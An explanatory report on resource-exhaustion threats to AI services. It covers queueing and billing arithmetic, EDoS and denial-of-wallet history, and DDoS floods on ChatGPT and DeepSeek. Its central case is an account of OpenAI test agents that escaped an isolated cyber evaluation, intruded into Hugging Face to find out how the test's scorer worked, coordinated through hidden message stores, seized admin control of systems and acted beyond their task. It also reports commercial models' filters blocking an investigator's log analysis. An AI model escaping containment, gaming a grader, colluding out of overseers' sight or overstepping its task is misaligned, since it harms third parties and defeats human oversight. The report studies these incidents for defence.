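# Could AI agents be turned against the computing power and services of rival labs?

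## What it means to exhaust an AI service, and who pays

In computer security, resource exhaustion is harm caused by using up a service's capacity or its owner's budget, without taking or altering anything. The best-known form is the denial-of-service (DoS) attack, which makes a website unreachable by sending it more requests than it can handle. When the requests come from many machines at once, it is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. AI companies are exposed to this harm because they offer their models to the general public and every answer takes time on expensive chips.

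An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions on a computer or network towards a goal. Agents use a lot of model output themselves, and they can also operate accounts, browsers and servers. Could they degrade a competing AI company's service by consuming its computing power? They might do so on an adversary's orders, after being hijacked, or by carrying a task too far.

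Exhausting an AI service means overloading it. The service still has all its data and secrets, and it usually works as before once the load goes away. This makes exhaustion different from stealing customer records or a model's weights (the very large file of numbers that training produces and that amounts to the model itself), and from tampering with a model, for instance by planting instructions that make it give harmful answers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction. The attacks it reviews make a model generate far more text than the task needs, which slows the service and raises its cost without leaking data or producing dangerous output.

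Real incidents often use up a service's capacity in pursuit of something else. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense. They want the models' answers, and the bill is a by-product. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and AI companies object when a rival does it without permission. It can use a lot of the target's computing power, but the aim is to copy the model. Neither practice is evidence that anyone set out to exhaust a service, but both are evidence of how much capacity an outsider can consume before somebody stops it.

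### How a lab serves a model

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It needs compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centre capacity used to train and run models. Providers measure and bill the work in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word.

Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, describe how a server handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the chip's memory. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip must read back everything it has stored about the request, so the speed of its memory limits how fast it can write, and each step takes a little longer than the last.

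Customers share the chips. Each pass through the model requires loading its weights from memory, which takes the same work whether the pass serves one request or many, so servers process tokens from many people's requests together in a batch. Requests that do not fit in the batch wait in a queue, and when a request finishes, a waiting one can take its place on the next pass. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, a pass takes a fixed time plus a further amount for every active request, so each added request slightly slows all the others.

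An operator can shorten the queue by running more copies of the model on more chips, but running too many wastes expensive hardware. Ramani and Tantawi, who work at IBM, tested a controller that added copies according to predicted delay. On a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips, while the load rose fourfold, it missed its speed targets in 7 of 127 control cycles. Another method, based only on the volume of tokens, ran fewer copies and missed the targets in 27 of 128. Keeping service steady requires spare capacity, which someone has to pay for even when demand is ordinary.

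AI companies have little spare computing capacity. Estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, suggest that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. In November 2026 the analyst Nick Patience noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had listed roughly $895 billion of compute commitments in its stock-market filing, with $70 billion due over the following twelve months. He also cited a survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude had seen usage limits or capacity caps slow or block work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Because these limits already slow work in ordinary conditions, it is harder to establish that someone caused a particular slowdown deliberately.

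### Two formulas

Simple arithmetic covers the cost of a metered service:

bill = requests × tokens per request × price per token

Suppose a hypothetical company's chatbot handles 10,000 requests a day at 2,000 tokens each, and a million tokens cost $5. The daily bill is $100. If the average request grows to 20,000 tokens, the bill rises to $1,000 even though the number of requests stays the same. Researchers call this tenfold increase the amplification factor, which is the resources consumed under attack divided by the resources consumed in normal use for the same task. This is why a rate limit, a cap on what one customer may use in a given time, can count tokens as well as requests.

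Delay behaves less intuitively. For the simplest queue in mathematics, with a single server and requests arriving at random, the average time from arrival to completion is:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

The table below is for a hypothetical server that can complete 100 requests a second. The last column shows the number of requests in the system at a typical moment, including the one in progress.

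| Requests arriving per second | Mean time | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 4 |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Between the last two rows, traffic grows by about 4% and the delay grows fivefold. Adding the same four requests a second to a load of 50 would raise the mean time only from 20 milliseconds to about 22. At 100 or more requests a second, the formula no longer applies, because requests arrive at least as fast as the server can finish them and the queue has no steady length. The effect of an unwanted load therefore depends heavily on how busy the service already was, which outsiders rarely know.

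Real AI services differ from the formula, which describes a server that handles one request at a time, with customers who arrive independently and never give up. Actual traffic comes in bursts. Ramani and Tantawi, whose own model also assumes random arrivals, cite a 213-day record of traffic to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services that was much more variable. They warn that their model therefore underestimates waits, and does so by more as a server nears its limit. Operators can also add machines, or protect the server by turning requests away, which leaves customers with an error message.

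Capacity also depends on the length of requests, so an overload can come from longer requests as well as from more of them. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, worked out how many requests a chip can sustain when memory is the bottleneck. Roughly, they divide the chip's memory by the memory an average request occupies, added up over every step from the first piece of the prompt to the last word of the reply. That total rises faster than the length of the reply, because a longer reply takes up more memory and holds it for longer. By their formula, a 1,000-token prompt that the chip reads in two equal pieces uses about 2.4 times as much memory in total if the reply runs to 1,000 tokens instead of 500, so the chip can complete only about 40% as many such requests.

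Nie and colleagues also proved that once requests arrive faster than the sustainable rate, the backlog grows without bound, however the requests are scheduled. To stop it growing, the operator must add capacity or accept less work. Their predicted limits were typically within 10% of those measured on real chips.

### From denial of service to "unbounded consumption"

Denial-of-service attacks are about as old as the commercial internet. Probably the first was in September 1996, when a flood of connection requests disabled Panix, an early internet provider, for several days. By 2008, people were selling such attacks as a service. *An Ad for DDoS Services* (Zeltser, 2008) translates a Russian advertisement in which the seller promised to "eliminate competition" for customers. The advertisement is evidence that sellers expected some buyers to target business rivals, but it doesn't show how many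 such buyers they found.

That same year Christofer Hoff, a security architect at the technology company Unisys, coined the term "economic denial of sustainability", or EDoS. Companies had begun to rent computers from cloud providers by the hour, often with software that automatically rented more as traffic rose. Hoff saw that an attacker could leave such a website online but make it too expensive to run. He called DDoS attacks "blunt force trauma" and EDoS "death by a thousand cuts", in a passage that Fortaine (2010), in *OBESEUS*, later quoted to a mailing list of network operators. His example was an online shop with a stream of automated visitors who never buy. Each visit looks legitimate, but the shop pays its cloud provider for the extra use and gets no sales from it. Few companies had software that compared visits with purchases, so few would notice.

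The billing was what was new. *How to Blow Up a Cloud* (Pfister, 2009) pointed out that a small stream of bogus requests would hardly affect a company with its own machines, since it would only use capacity that was already idle. On rented machines, the same requests increase the company's bill.

Many engineers disliked the new term. "All DDoS is 'EDoS'", wrote Dobbins (2009), of the network security firm Arbor Networks. He argued that floods had always meant lost revenue, extra staff time and new equipment for their victims, and that fraudsters were already using fake clicks to exhaust rivals' advertising budgets. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009) started a discussion among cloud engineers, in which one participant recalled a trick from the early days of the personal computer. People with a grudge against a company would advertise its toll-free sales number as a free sex line, and the calls would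 overwhelm its phones. Hoff joined the thread and conceded that the idea was "not particularly new", but he was concerned that only the largest internet companies had built defences against it, while most businesses expected their cloud provider to cope.

Dobbins was right about motive, since few people would bother with an attack that cost the victim nothing. The distinction is still useful for defence, because an outage is obvious within minutes, whereas an inflated bill may be mistaken for a sign of success until somebody compares it with revenue.

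A reader of Pfister's article raised a more damaging objection, asking how many real businesses could survive one hosting bill but fail at twice that amount, since a much larger increase would attract notice. Probably very few ordinary websites fit that description. A business that pays a model provider for every answer is less able to absorb a doubling in usage, because usage makes up more of its costs.

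Both early discussions also covered accidents. Pfister thought a software bug was far more likely than an attacker to set off runaway growth. In Cohen's thread, an engineer said that Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, had remarked that software errors caused most cases of customers launching large numbers of cloud machines.

The phrase "denial of wallet" came later, with "serverless" cloud computing, in which a customer pays for each run of a small program instead of renting machines, and the provider can run almost unlimited copies at once. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as deliberately and continually triggering such programs until the bills exhaust the owner's funds. The name had already appeared in a report on serverless security, but theirs was the first academic analysis. Because they knew of no publicly recorded case, they based their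 figures on simulation and published price lists. In one scenario, the attack cost the victim roughly $40,000 in a month.

Kelly and colleagues also considered why a rival firm might mount such an attack. They imagined a company that secretly inflates a start-up's traffic. The start-up pays the growing bills, then borrows and expands because it seems popular. When the fake users vanish, it is left in debt without the demand it expanded to meet. This scenario is plausible but entirely hypothetical. Their point about remedies has held up better. A usage cap limits the owner's bill, but once the service reaches the cap, it turns away real customers, which for them is an outage.

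OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers any application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and it groups outages, degraded service, denial of wallet and the copying of a model through its answers under one weakness. The grouping makes sense for defenders because the same limits and monitoring help against all of them. But the category is too broad to help establish what happened in a particular case, since someone copying a model and someone trying to disrupt the service may send similar traffic for quite different reasons.

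### Who gets the bill

A cloud provider may own the chips behind an AI service, a lab trains and serves the model, and a third company may build a product on it. Who loses money when usage grows out of control depends on the contracts between them.

Software companies mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and the lab charges for each token. Under this metered billing, the lab earns revenue even from unwanted requests, and the account holder bears the loss. A business with a free chatbot is most exposed, because strangers decide how much it consumes. Metering also makes it harder to hurt the lab itself, because an attacker who flooded it with requests through a paid account would be paying the lab for them. The lab would lose only if those requests crowded out more valuable customers, which requires a service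 already close to capacity.

Under a flat subscription, the customer pays the same each month, and the lab instead absorbs the cost of heavy use, up to the plan's limit. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, an agent tool from another developer, on their flat-rate plans. It moved that use to per-token billing, which passed the cost of heavy use back to customers. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the Anthropic manager Boris Cherny as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Customers running agents had used enough compute to make Anthropic change its terms, even though none of them was attacking it.

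When someone uses a stolen account, the provider first bills the account's rightful owner. Whether the owner has to pay depends on the contract and the provider's goodwill. In 2009, a participant in Cohen's thread compared this with advertising, noting that Google and Yahoo accepted liability for fraudulent clicks as a cost of doing business, while Amazon had accepted no such risk for its rented computers. If a provider cancels the charges, it bears the cost of serving the thief.

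Extra use of owned hardware adds only electricity to the owner's bills, but it delays or displaces other work the machines could have done. Pfister's reassurance about idle capacity holds only when some capacity is idle, and an AI lab short of chips has little. A lab that has committed to paying for a fixed block of rented capacity for years is in nearly the same position as an owner. Unwanted requests may add little to what it owes, but they displace requests it could have charged for, or training runs and experiments that needed the same chips.

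### Where an agent comes in

An attacker doesn't need AI to do any of this. The floods of the 1990s and 2000s came from simple programs that sent the same request over and over. An agent could be involved in three ways, which differ in who is to blame and what would have prevented the harm.

An adversary could direct its own agents against a service, using them to open accounts, vary their requests or respond to defences. These agents would be doing what their operator wanted, so the remedy lies in the target's defences and the law. An outsider could also hijack someone else's agent and make it act against its owner's wishes. The owner of such a compromised agent may be paying for the attack without knowing about it. Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory attack that inserted extra work into an agent's reasoning, so that the agent did computation for the attacker while its visible answers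 still looked normal.

An agent might also overreach without anyone intending harm. Given a legitimate task by its owner, it might consume far more resources than the task warrants or use systems without permission. Zhang and colleagues note a mild version, in which agents that operate computers sometimes start background processes with no condition for ending them, and these keep using a server's resources. The problem resembles the bugs that some early cloud engineers worried about more than attackers.

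The same questions apply to any reported case. Who sent the load, and did an agent do anything that an ordinary script could not have done? How did the load affect availability or cost, based on published measurements where they exist? Was it stopped by a limit, a person who noticed, the sender's own decision, or something else? How certain is the attribution (the finding about who was behind it)? A company can know exactly which accounts produced a surge and still not know who controlled them or why.

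Intent is the hardest part to establish, because heavy legitimate use and slow deliberate exhaustion can look alike in the logs. One engineer in Cohen's thread asked how a provider could tell an attack from the automated checks customers run to see whether a service meets the speed guaranteed in its contract. He said those checks alone could amount to substantial traffic on a large service.

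## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. No person told the agents to break into these systems, which run the company's live service. Of the public cases, this comes closest to one AI company's agents attacking another's computing capacity, because the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's machines. But they were looking for information, and the outage OpenAI reported affected one of its own internal services.

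### The intrusion

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the test environment isolated from the internet. To measure the most the models could do, it had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service they could reach from the test environment.

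The agents ran on two models. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. The other, which did most of the agents' work, was an unreleased research model of about the same size that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

For more than a week, neither company knew that it was looking at one half of the same event:

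| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test; they let it continue | |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service; staff then find that agents had taken control of it | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents run code on production machines |
| 16 July | | Discloses an intrusion by an unknown party |
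| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the test | Confirms that the two investigations match |
| 21 July | Announces that the agents were its own | |
| 25 July | Halts training and inference for the research model | |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for the platform. They gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that engineers manage together. Without knowing how many workers Hugging Face had in all, it is hard to judge how large a share the 41 were.

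METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of how many agents were involved. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent, acting as coordinator, handed out hundreds of assignments.

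These counts are approximate. METR warns that its data missed a small fraction of the activity and that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### What the agents wanted

Accounts of what the agents were looking for differ slightly. In an article on Hugging Face's findings, the business magazine Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching the platform's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents could pass only by fooling the scorer, because the flaw they had to exploit turned out not to be exploitable, which the test's developers hadn't realised.

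METR's version is probably more accurate because its investigators read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. In both versions, the agents picked Hugging Face because it might hold material about the test, not because of its customers or computing capacity.

In this case, agents carried a task too far. No outsider had hijacked them, and OpenAI had not ordered an attack. METR found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

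The intrusion is debatable evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic reviews that surround its public products, and argues that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That is a fair reason not to expect the same from a customer's coding assistant. But an adversary who builds or runs a model independently could leave the safeguards out too, and OpenAI itself warns that attackers may adopt collectives of autonomous agents.

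### The outage of 4 July

A week before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents used one service so heavily that it stopped working. The service supplied the test environments with software packages, the ready-made components that programs rely on. Agents had also been using it since May to leave messages for one another, and from 26 June some of them had administrator-level control of it. It became unavailable late on 4 July, which OpenAI attributes to "sustained high-volume agent activity". *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also reports that the agents' activity overloaded the service.

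The effect was resource exhaustion, though neither the agents nor anyone else seems to have intended it. The agents relied on the service for their packages and messages, so the outage hindered them.

OpenAI describes the load only in general terms. Without the number of requests, or the service's normal traffic and capacity, an outsider can't calculate an amplification factor or judge how close the service already was to its limit. It is also unclear whether the agents' control of the service helped bring it down, or whether the same volume of ordinary requests would have been enough.

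Load on the package service built up because many agents, working on separate tasks, all used it. An ordinary script could also overload such a service, but no programmer had written one here. Many of the workloads shared one set of credentials, which probably made it harder to tell which agent was responsible for what.

The outage exposed the break-in. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but responders traced the activity to the cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The service's failure triggered another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the requests agents could make. If the agents had used less capacity, their control of the service might have gone unnoticed for longer.

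The repairs didn't hold for long. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet.

OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the functioning and availability of its products. The package service was part of the research environment, so its failure interrupted experiments but not ChatGPT.

### Whether Hugging Face's services suffered

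Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no outage or slowdown. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company, which said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company apologized for "any disruption this caused" but gave no examples. OpenAI's account of the same days also focuses on what the agents read, copied and ran.

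The platform's users would have noticed a long outage, and Hugging Face would have had little reason to leave it out of a public notice. A brief slowdown is harder to rule out, because few people would have noticed it and the company might not have thought it worth including.

The activity also seems too slow for an attempt to overwhelm the site with traffic. Fortune put the total at 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. That averages about one action every 20 seconds over four days, or one every 12 seconds if all of them fell within the two and a half days of most intense activity. This is a crude measure, because a single action can start a long job, but anyone trying to overwhelm a large website would send requests much faster.

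The agents used some of Hugging Face's computing power. They ran commands on the 41 workers and also started new workloads in two connected clusters. OpenAI takes the new workloads as proof that the agents could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. Judging by the level of control they reached, they might well have been able to interrupt the service, though nobody has reported that they tried.

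Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who co-wrote *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's longer technical account published on 27 July, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. At one point it asked a system to simulate an action instead of carrying it out. Such caution limits the damage but also makes an intruder harder to notice, and the agents had good reason to keep the machines running while they searched them.

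The agents also used two other companies' resources. They stored files in an account on the platform of a company that OpenAI does not name, and OpenAI found no evidence that this affected the accessibility of that company's systems. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for part of the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. In both cases the agents used someone else's storage or computing time without permission, much as in LLMjacking, though the published accounts describe no lasting strain on either service.

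OpenAI's own test probably used more computing power than anything else in the episode. Hundreds of agents reasoned at length for days, all on chips that OpenAI was paying for.

### How the companies established who was responsible

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried it out, but it didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. It thought the attacker might have been using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an openly available model that had none. OpenAI was worried about its own data and contacted Hugging Face as a customer.

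The link emerged on 20 July. While following up an alert about OpenAI's internal systems, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left on an outside platform. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside account that the agents had used for storage.

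Few cyberattacks are attributed this firmly. The two companies' evidence matches, OpenAI has admitted its role, and outside investigators have read the agents' reasoning. But most of the evidence about intent came from OpenAI's own records. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not why. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might have traced the traffic to an OpenAI machine and still not known whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered.

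It is less certain what ended the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and does not know why. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week and removed the agents from its clusters. OpenAI's controls cannot have ended the attack, because OpenAI did not stop the test until 20 July, a week after the agents had left Hugging Face.

### What the response cost

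The clean-up took far more of both companies' capacity than the traffic itself seems to have taken. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and had staff working around the clock. It also left a small part of the work to its users, advising them to replace their access tokens and check their recent activity.

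Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate the agents. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. It says this reduced days of work to hours. A victim without spare chips would have had more trouble doing the same.

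METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in API credits on its inquiry, which OpenAI provided free of charge, as well as three investigators' time. OpenAI also raised its usual rate limits so that the team could get through the data quickly. The $400,000 covers one outside review of part of the incident and excludes both companies' own investigations.

OpenAI had more to rebuild than Hugging Face did. After the agents left Hugging Face, other agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off the alert of 19 July. Staff then began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, along with its database and storage. They deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to pass messages. They temporarily cut off all outgoing network connections from the research environment, and they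 removed the package service from it.

Those measures would have affected researchers whose work was unrelated to the cyber test. The 4 July outage took down one service, and cyber tests resumed within three days. The precautions that followed the intrusion were broader and, in some cases, permanent.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work that used the research model and its close relatives, and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI now decides case by case whether any of this work may resume, under tighter network restrictions and monitoring.

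During the halt, OpenAI lost time on a model it had already paid to train and could not use that model in its research. It kept its computing capacity, since the chips could presumably run something else. The loss came from OpenAI's own decision, not from the load the agents had created, so it does not count as resource exhaustion. But it shows that an incident can disrupt an AI company's work without overloading anything, because a company that can no longer trust a system may have to switch it off.

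### A platform more than a rival

Hugging Face is an AI company, but it is more a platform for models and datasets made by others than a direct rival of OpenAI, which was one of its customers. Nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from the intrusion, and no human or agent set out to exhaust Hugging Face's capacity. The case is good evidence that agents can get into another AI company's production systems without a person guiding them, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a firm would send agents to disrupt a competitor.

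A smaller case followed in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving a company called Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The events took place during a third-party alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. The agents accessed no private data. Epoch, which studies AI and publishes data about it, is not a rival lab either.

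In both cases, agents taking a test targeted a real organisation outside it. The Epoch case is much weaker evidence of capability, because the agents got far less, but it suggests that the underlying problem wasn't confined to one faulty environment at OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The state relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large.

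OpenAI and California disagree most sharply about whether the company should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI announced it as an "unprecedented cyber incident", but California calls it "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI knew how dangerous the models were but still tested them in a setting with exploitable weaknesses and too little oversight, and in the preceding weeks it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's own report partly supports this account, recording that an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission around 26 May and that staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response, but this is not an admission that it knew what the agents would do to Hugging Face.

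In the complaint, California also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face bore costs of this kind when it rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, even though no outage was reported.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) adds that the state is seeking restitution and civil penalties. Each defendant would pay $2,500 per violation, and the trial would determine the number of violations. At that rate, even 10,000 violations would cost each defendant $25 million, so a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models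 could matter more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards.

California disputes that the company has been open. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had publicly reported 27, according to YAC News. The public cannot check whose systems the agents reached in the other cases, which number more than 50, or whether the agents overloaded any of those systems.

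## Traffic floods against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Other attackers have deliberately tried to take AI services offline, which OpenAI's agents did not set out to do to Hugging Face. In November 2023 a flood of traffic disrupted ChatGPT for about a day. US prosecutors have charged two men over a campaign that included that attack. In January 2025 attackers repeatedly flooded DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with traffic in the weeks around the release of its best-known model. Nobody has publicly identified the people who ordered those attacks.

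### ChatGPT, November 2023

ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and two smaller services failed intermittently in November 2023 during what OpenAI suspected was a DDoS attack. OpenAI's public incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins just after noon in California on 8 November. The company announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages returned. That evening, nearly eight hours after the first entry, it attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It declared the incident over early the next afternoon, about 25 hours after the log began. Kovacs, in *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*, dates the first partial outages to 7 November, so the trouble lasted longer than the log suggests.

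Part of the delay in identifying the attack may have come from mistaking it for high demand. OpenAI had just launched new services, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that interest in them was "far outpacing our expectations", according to the technology news site The Stack. When ChatGPT first launched, the company's engineers had made the opposite mistake and taken real users for an attack. Customers couldn't tell the difference either, because they saw a message that the platform was at capacity, Kelly reported for CNN in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*. OpenAI told CNN that the incident had compromised no user information.

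OpenAI published no traffic figures, so outsiders do not know how large the flood was or what resources it used up. A flood can cause an outage by using up the computing power that runs the model, or by stopping customers from reaching the service, which may leave the chips idle.

It is also unclear what ended the attack. OpenAI was working to reduce its effects, but prosecutors allege that on 9 November the attackers moved on to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from traffic floods.

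### The case against Anonymous Sudan

Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. The group's stated reasons, according to Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT outage confirmed as DDoS attack* (2023), included OpenAI's dealings with Israel, the use of AI in weapons, and what the group considered ChatGPT's bias against Palestinians. The group also said it was targeting any American company. FBI agent Elliott Peterson wrote in an *Affidavit* sworn in March 2024 that the group had threatened further attacks unless OpenAI dismissed its head of research and changed ChatGPT's behaviour.

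Such a claim is weak evidence by itself because a group that sells attacks has an incentive to exaggerate. In March 2024, Anonymous Sudan posted a screenshot indicating that Facebook was down, but Peterson heard from a third party that Facebook's problems were internal.

Investigators have much better evidence than the group's posts. Peterson searched the server that controlled the group's attacks and matched many log entries to attacks it had claimed. He also interviewed Ahmed Omer, a Sudanese man who, according to the affidavit, admitted helping to run the group and its attack tool.

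The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accuses Ahmed Omer and his brother Alaa of conspiring to damage computers. It alleges that Ahmed Omer or an accomplice used the group's server to attack OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November 2023, "causing significant disruption" to ChatGPT. This allegation supports the conspiracy charge. The separate charges of causing damage concern Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, so a jury could convict the brothers without deciding who attacked OpenAI. In October 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) reported that both men had been in custody since March and that the US government would not say where.

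The indictment also covers a January 2024 attack on the API for Grok, xAI's model. If the allegations are correct, the same people attacked OpenAI and one of its competitors within about two months, which would be odd for someone working for either company.

At the time of the ChatGPT attack, the common theory was that Anonymous Sudan was Russian. Kovacs wrote that the group appeared to have no ties to Sudan, and that some people in the security industry suspected a link to the Russian government. Peterson's investigation pointed to leaders based in Sudan, although they sometimes seemed to work with pro-Russian hackers. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) reports that US officials do not believe any government or other third party financed the group. Correcting the public account took almost a year and required access to the attackers' server.

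Anonymous Sudan also had a commercial reason to pick famous victims. It rented out its attack tool, and prosecutors allege that its members added their contact details to posts about successful attacks. Whatever the group thought of AI, an outage at ChatGPT, which then had 100 million weekly users, would have been good advertising. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* reports a US attorney's statement that customers paid $600 or less to launch major attacks. Peterson found more than 100 users of the tool, including its administrators, and over 35,000 attacks in about a year. The indictment attributes the ChatGPT attack to the group's own members, not to a customer.

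### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model at a much lower cost, and DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Security teams at two Chinese companies, NSFOCUS and QAX, recorded attacks on DeepSeek over the same weeks. NSFOCUS published its findings in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). QAX's team, XLab, gave its findings to the state-run newspaper Global Times, which reported them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

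| January 2025 (Beijing time) | Attacks detected | DeepSeek's services |
|---|---|---|
| 3–13 | XLab suspects floods on five days | |
| 20 | NSFOCUS records a flood against the chat service | R1 released |
| 25–27 | NSFOCUS records one more flood against the chat service and three against the API | |
| 28 | XLab sees a peak between 3 and 4 a.m.; NSFOCUS records two new waves in the afternoon | DeepSeek announces attacks and limits new registrations; API not fully restored by 7 p.m. |
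| 29 | XLab still sees floods | API platform's page shows a maintenance notice |
| 30 | XLab sees two botnets join in | |

A botnet is a network of internet-connected devices that someone has infected with malicious software and can control remotely. XLab identified the two botnets as HailBot and Rapper Bot, and compared them to "professional hitmen" because they regularly took orders from paying customers. It counted over 100 times as many attack commands on 30 January as in the wave two days earlier. Because this figure measures commands rather than traffic, the flood was not necessarily 100 times as large.

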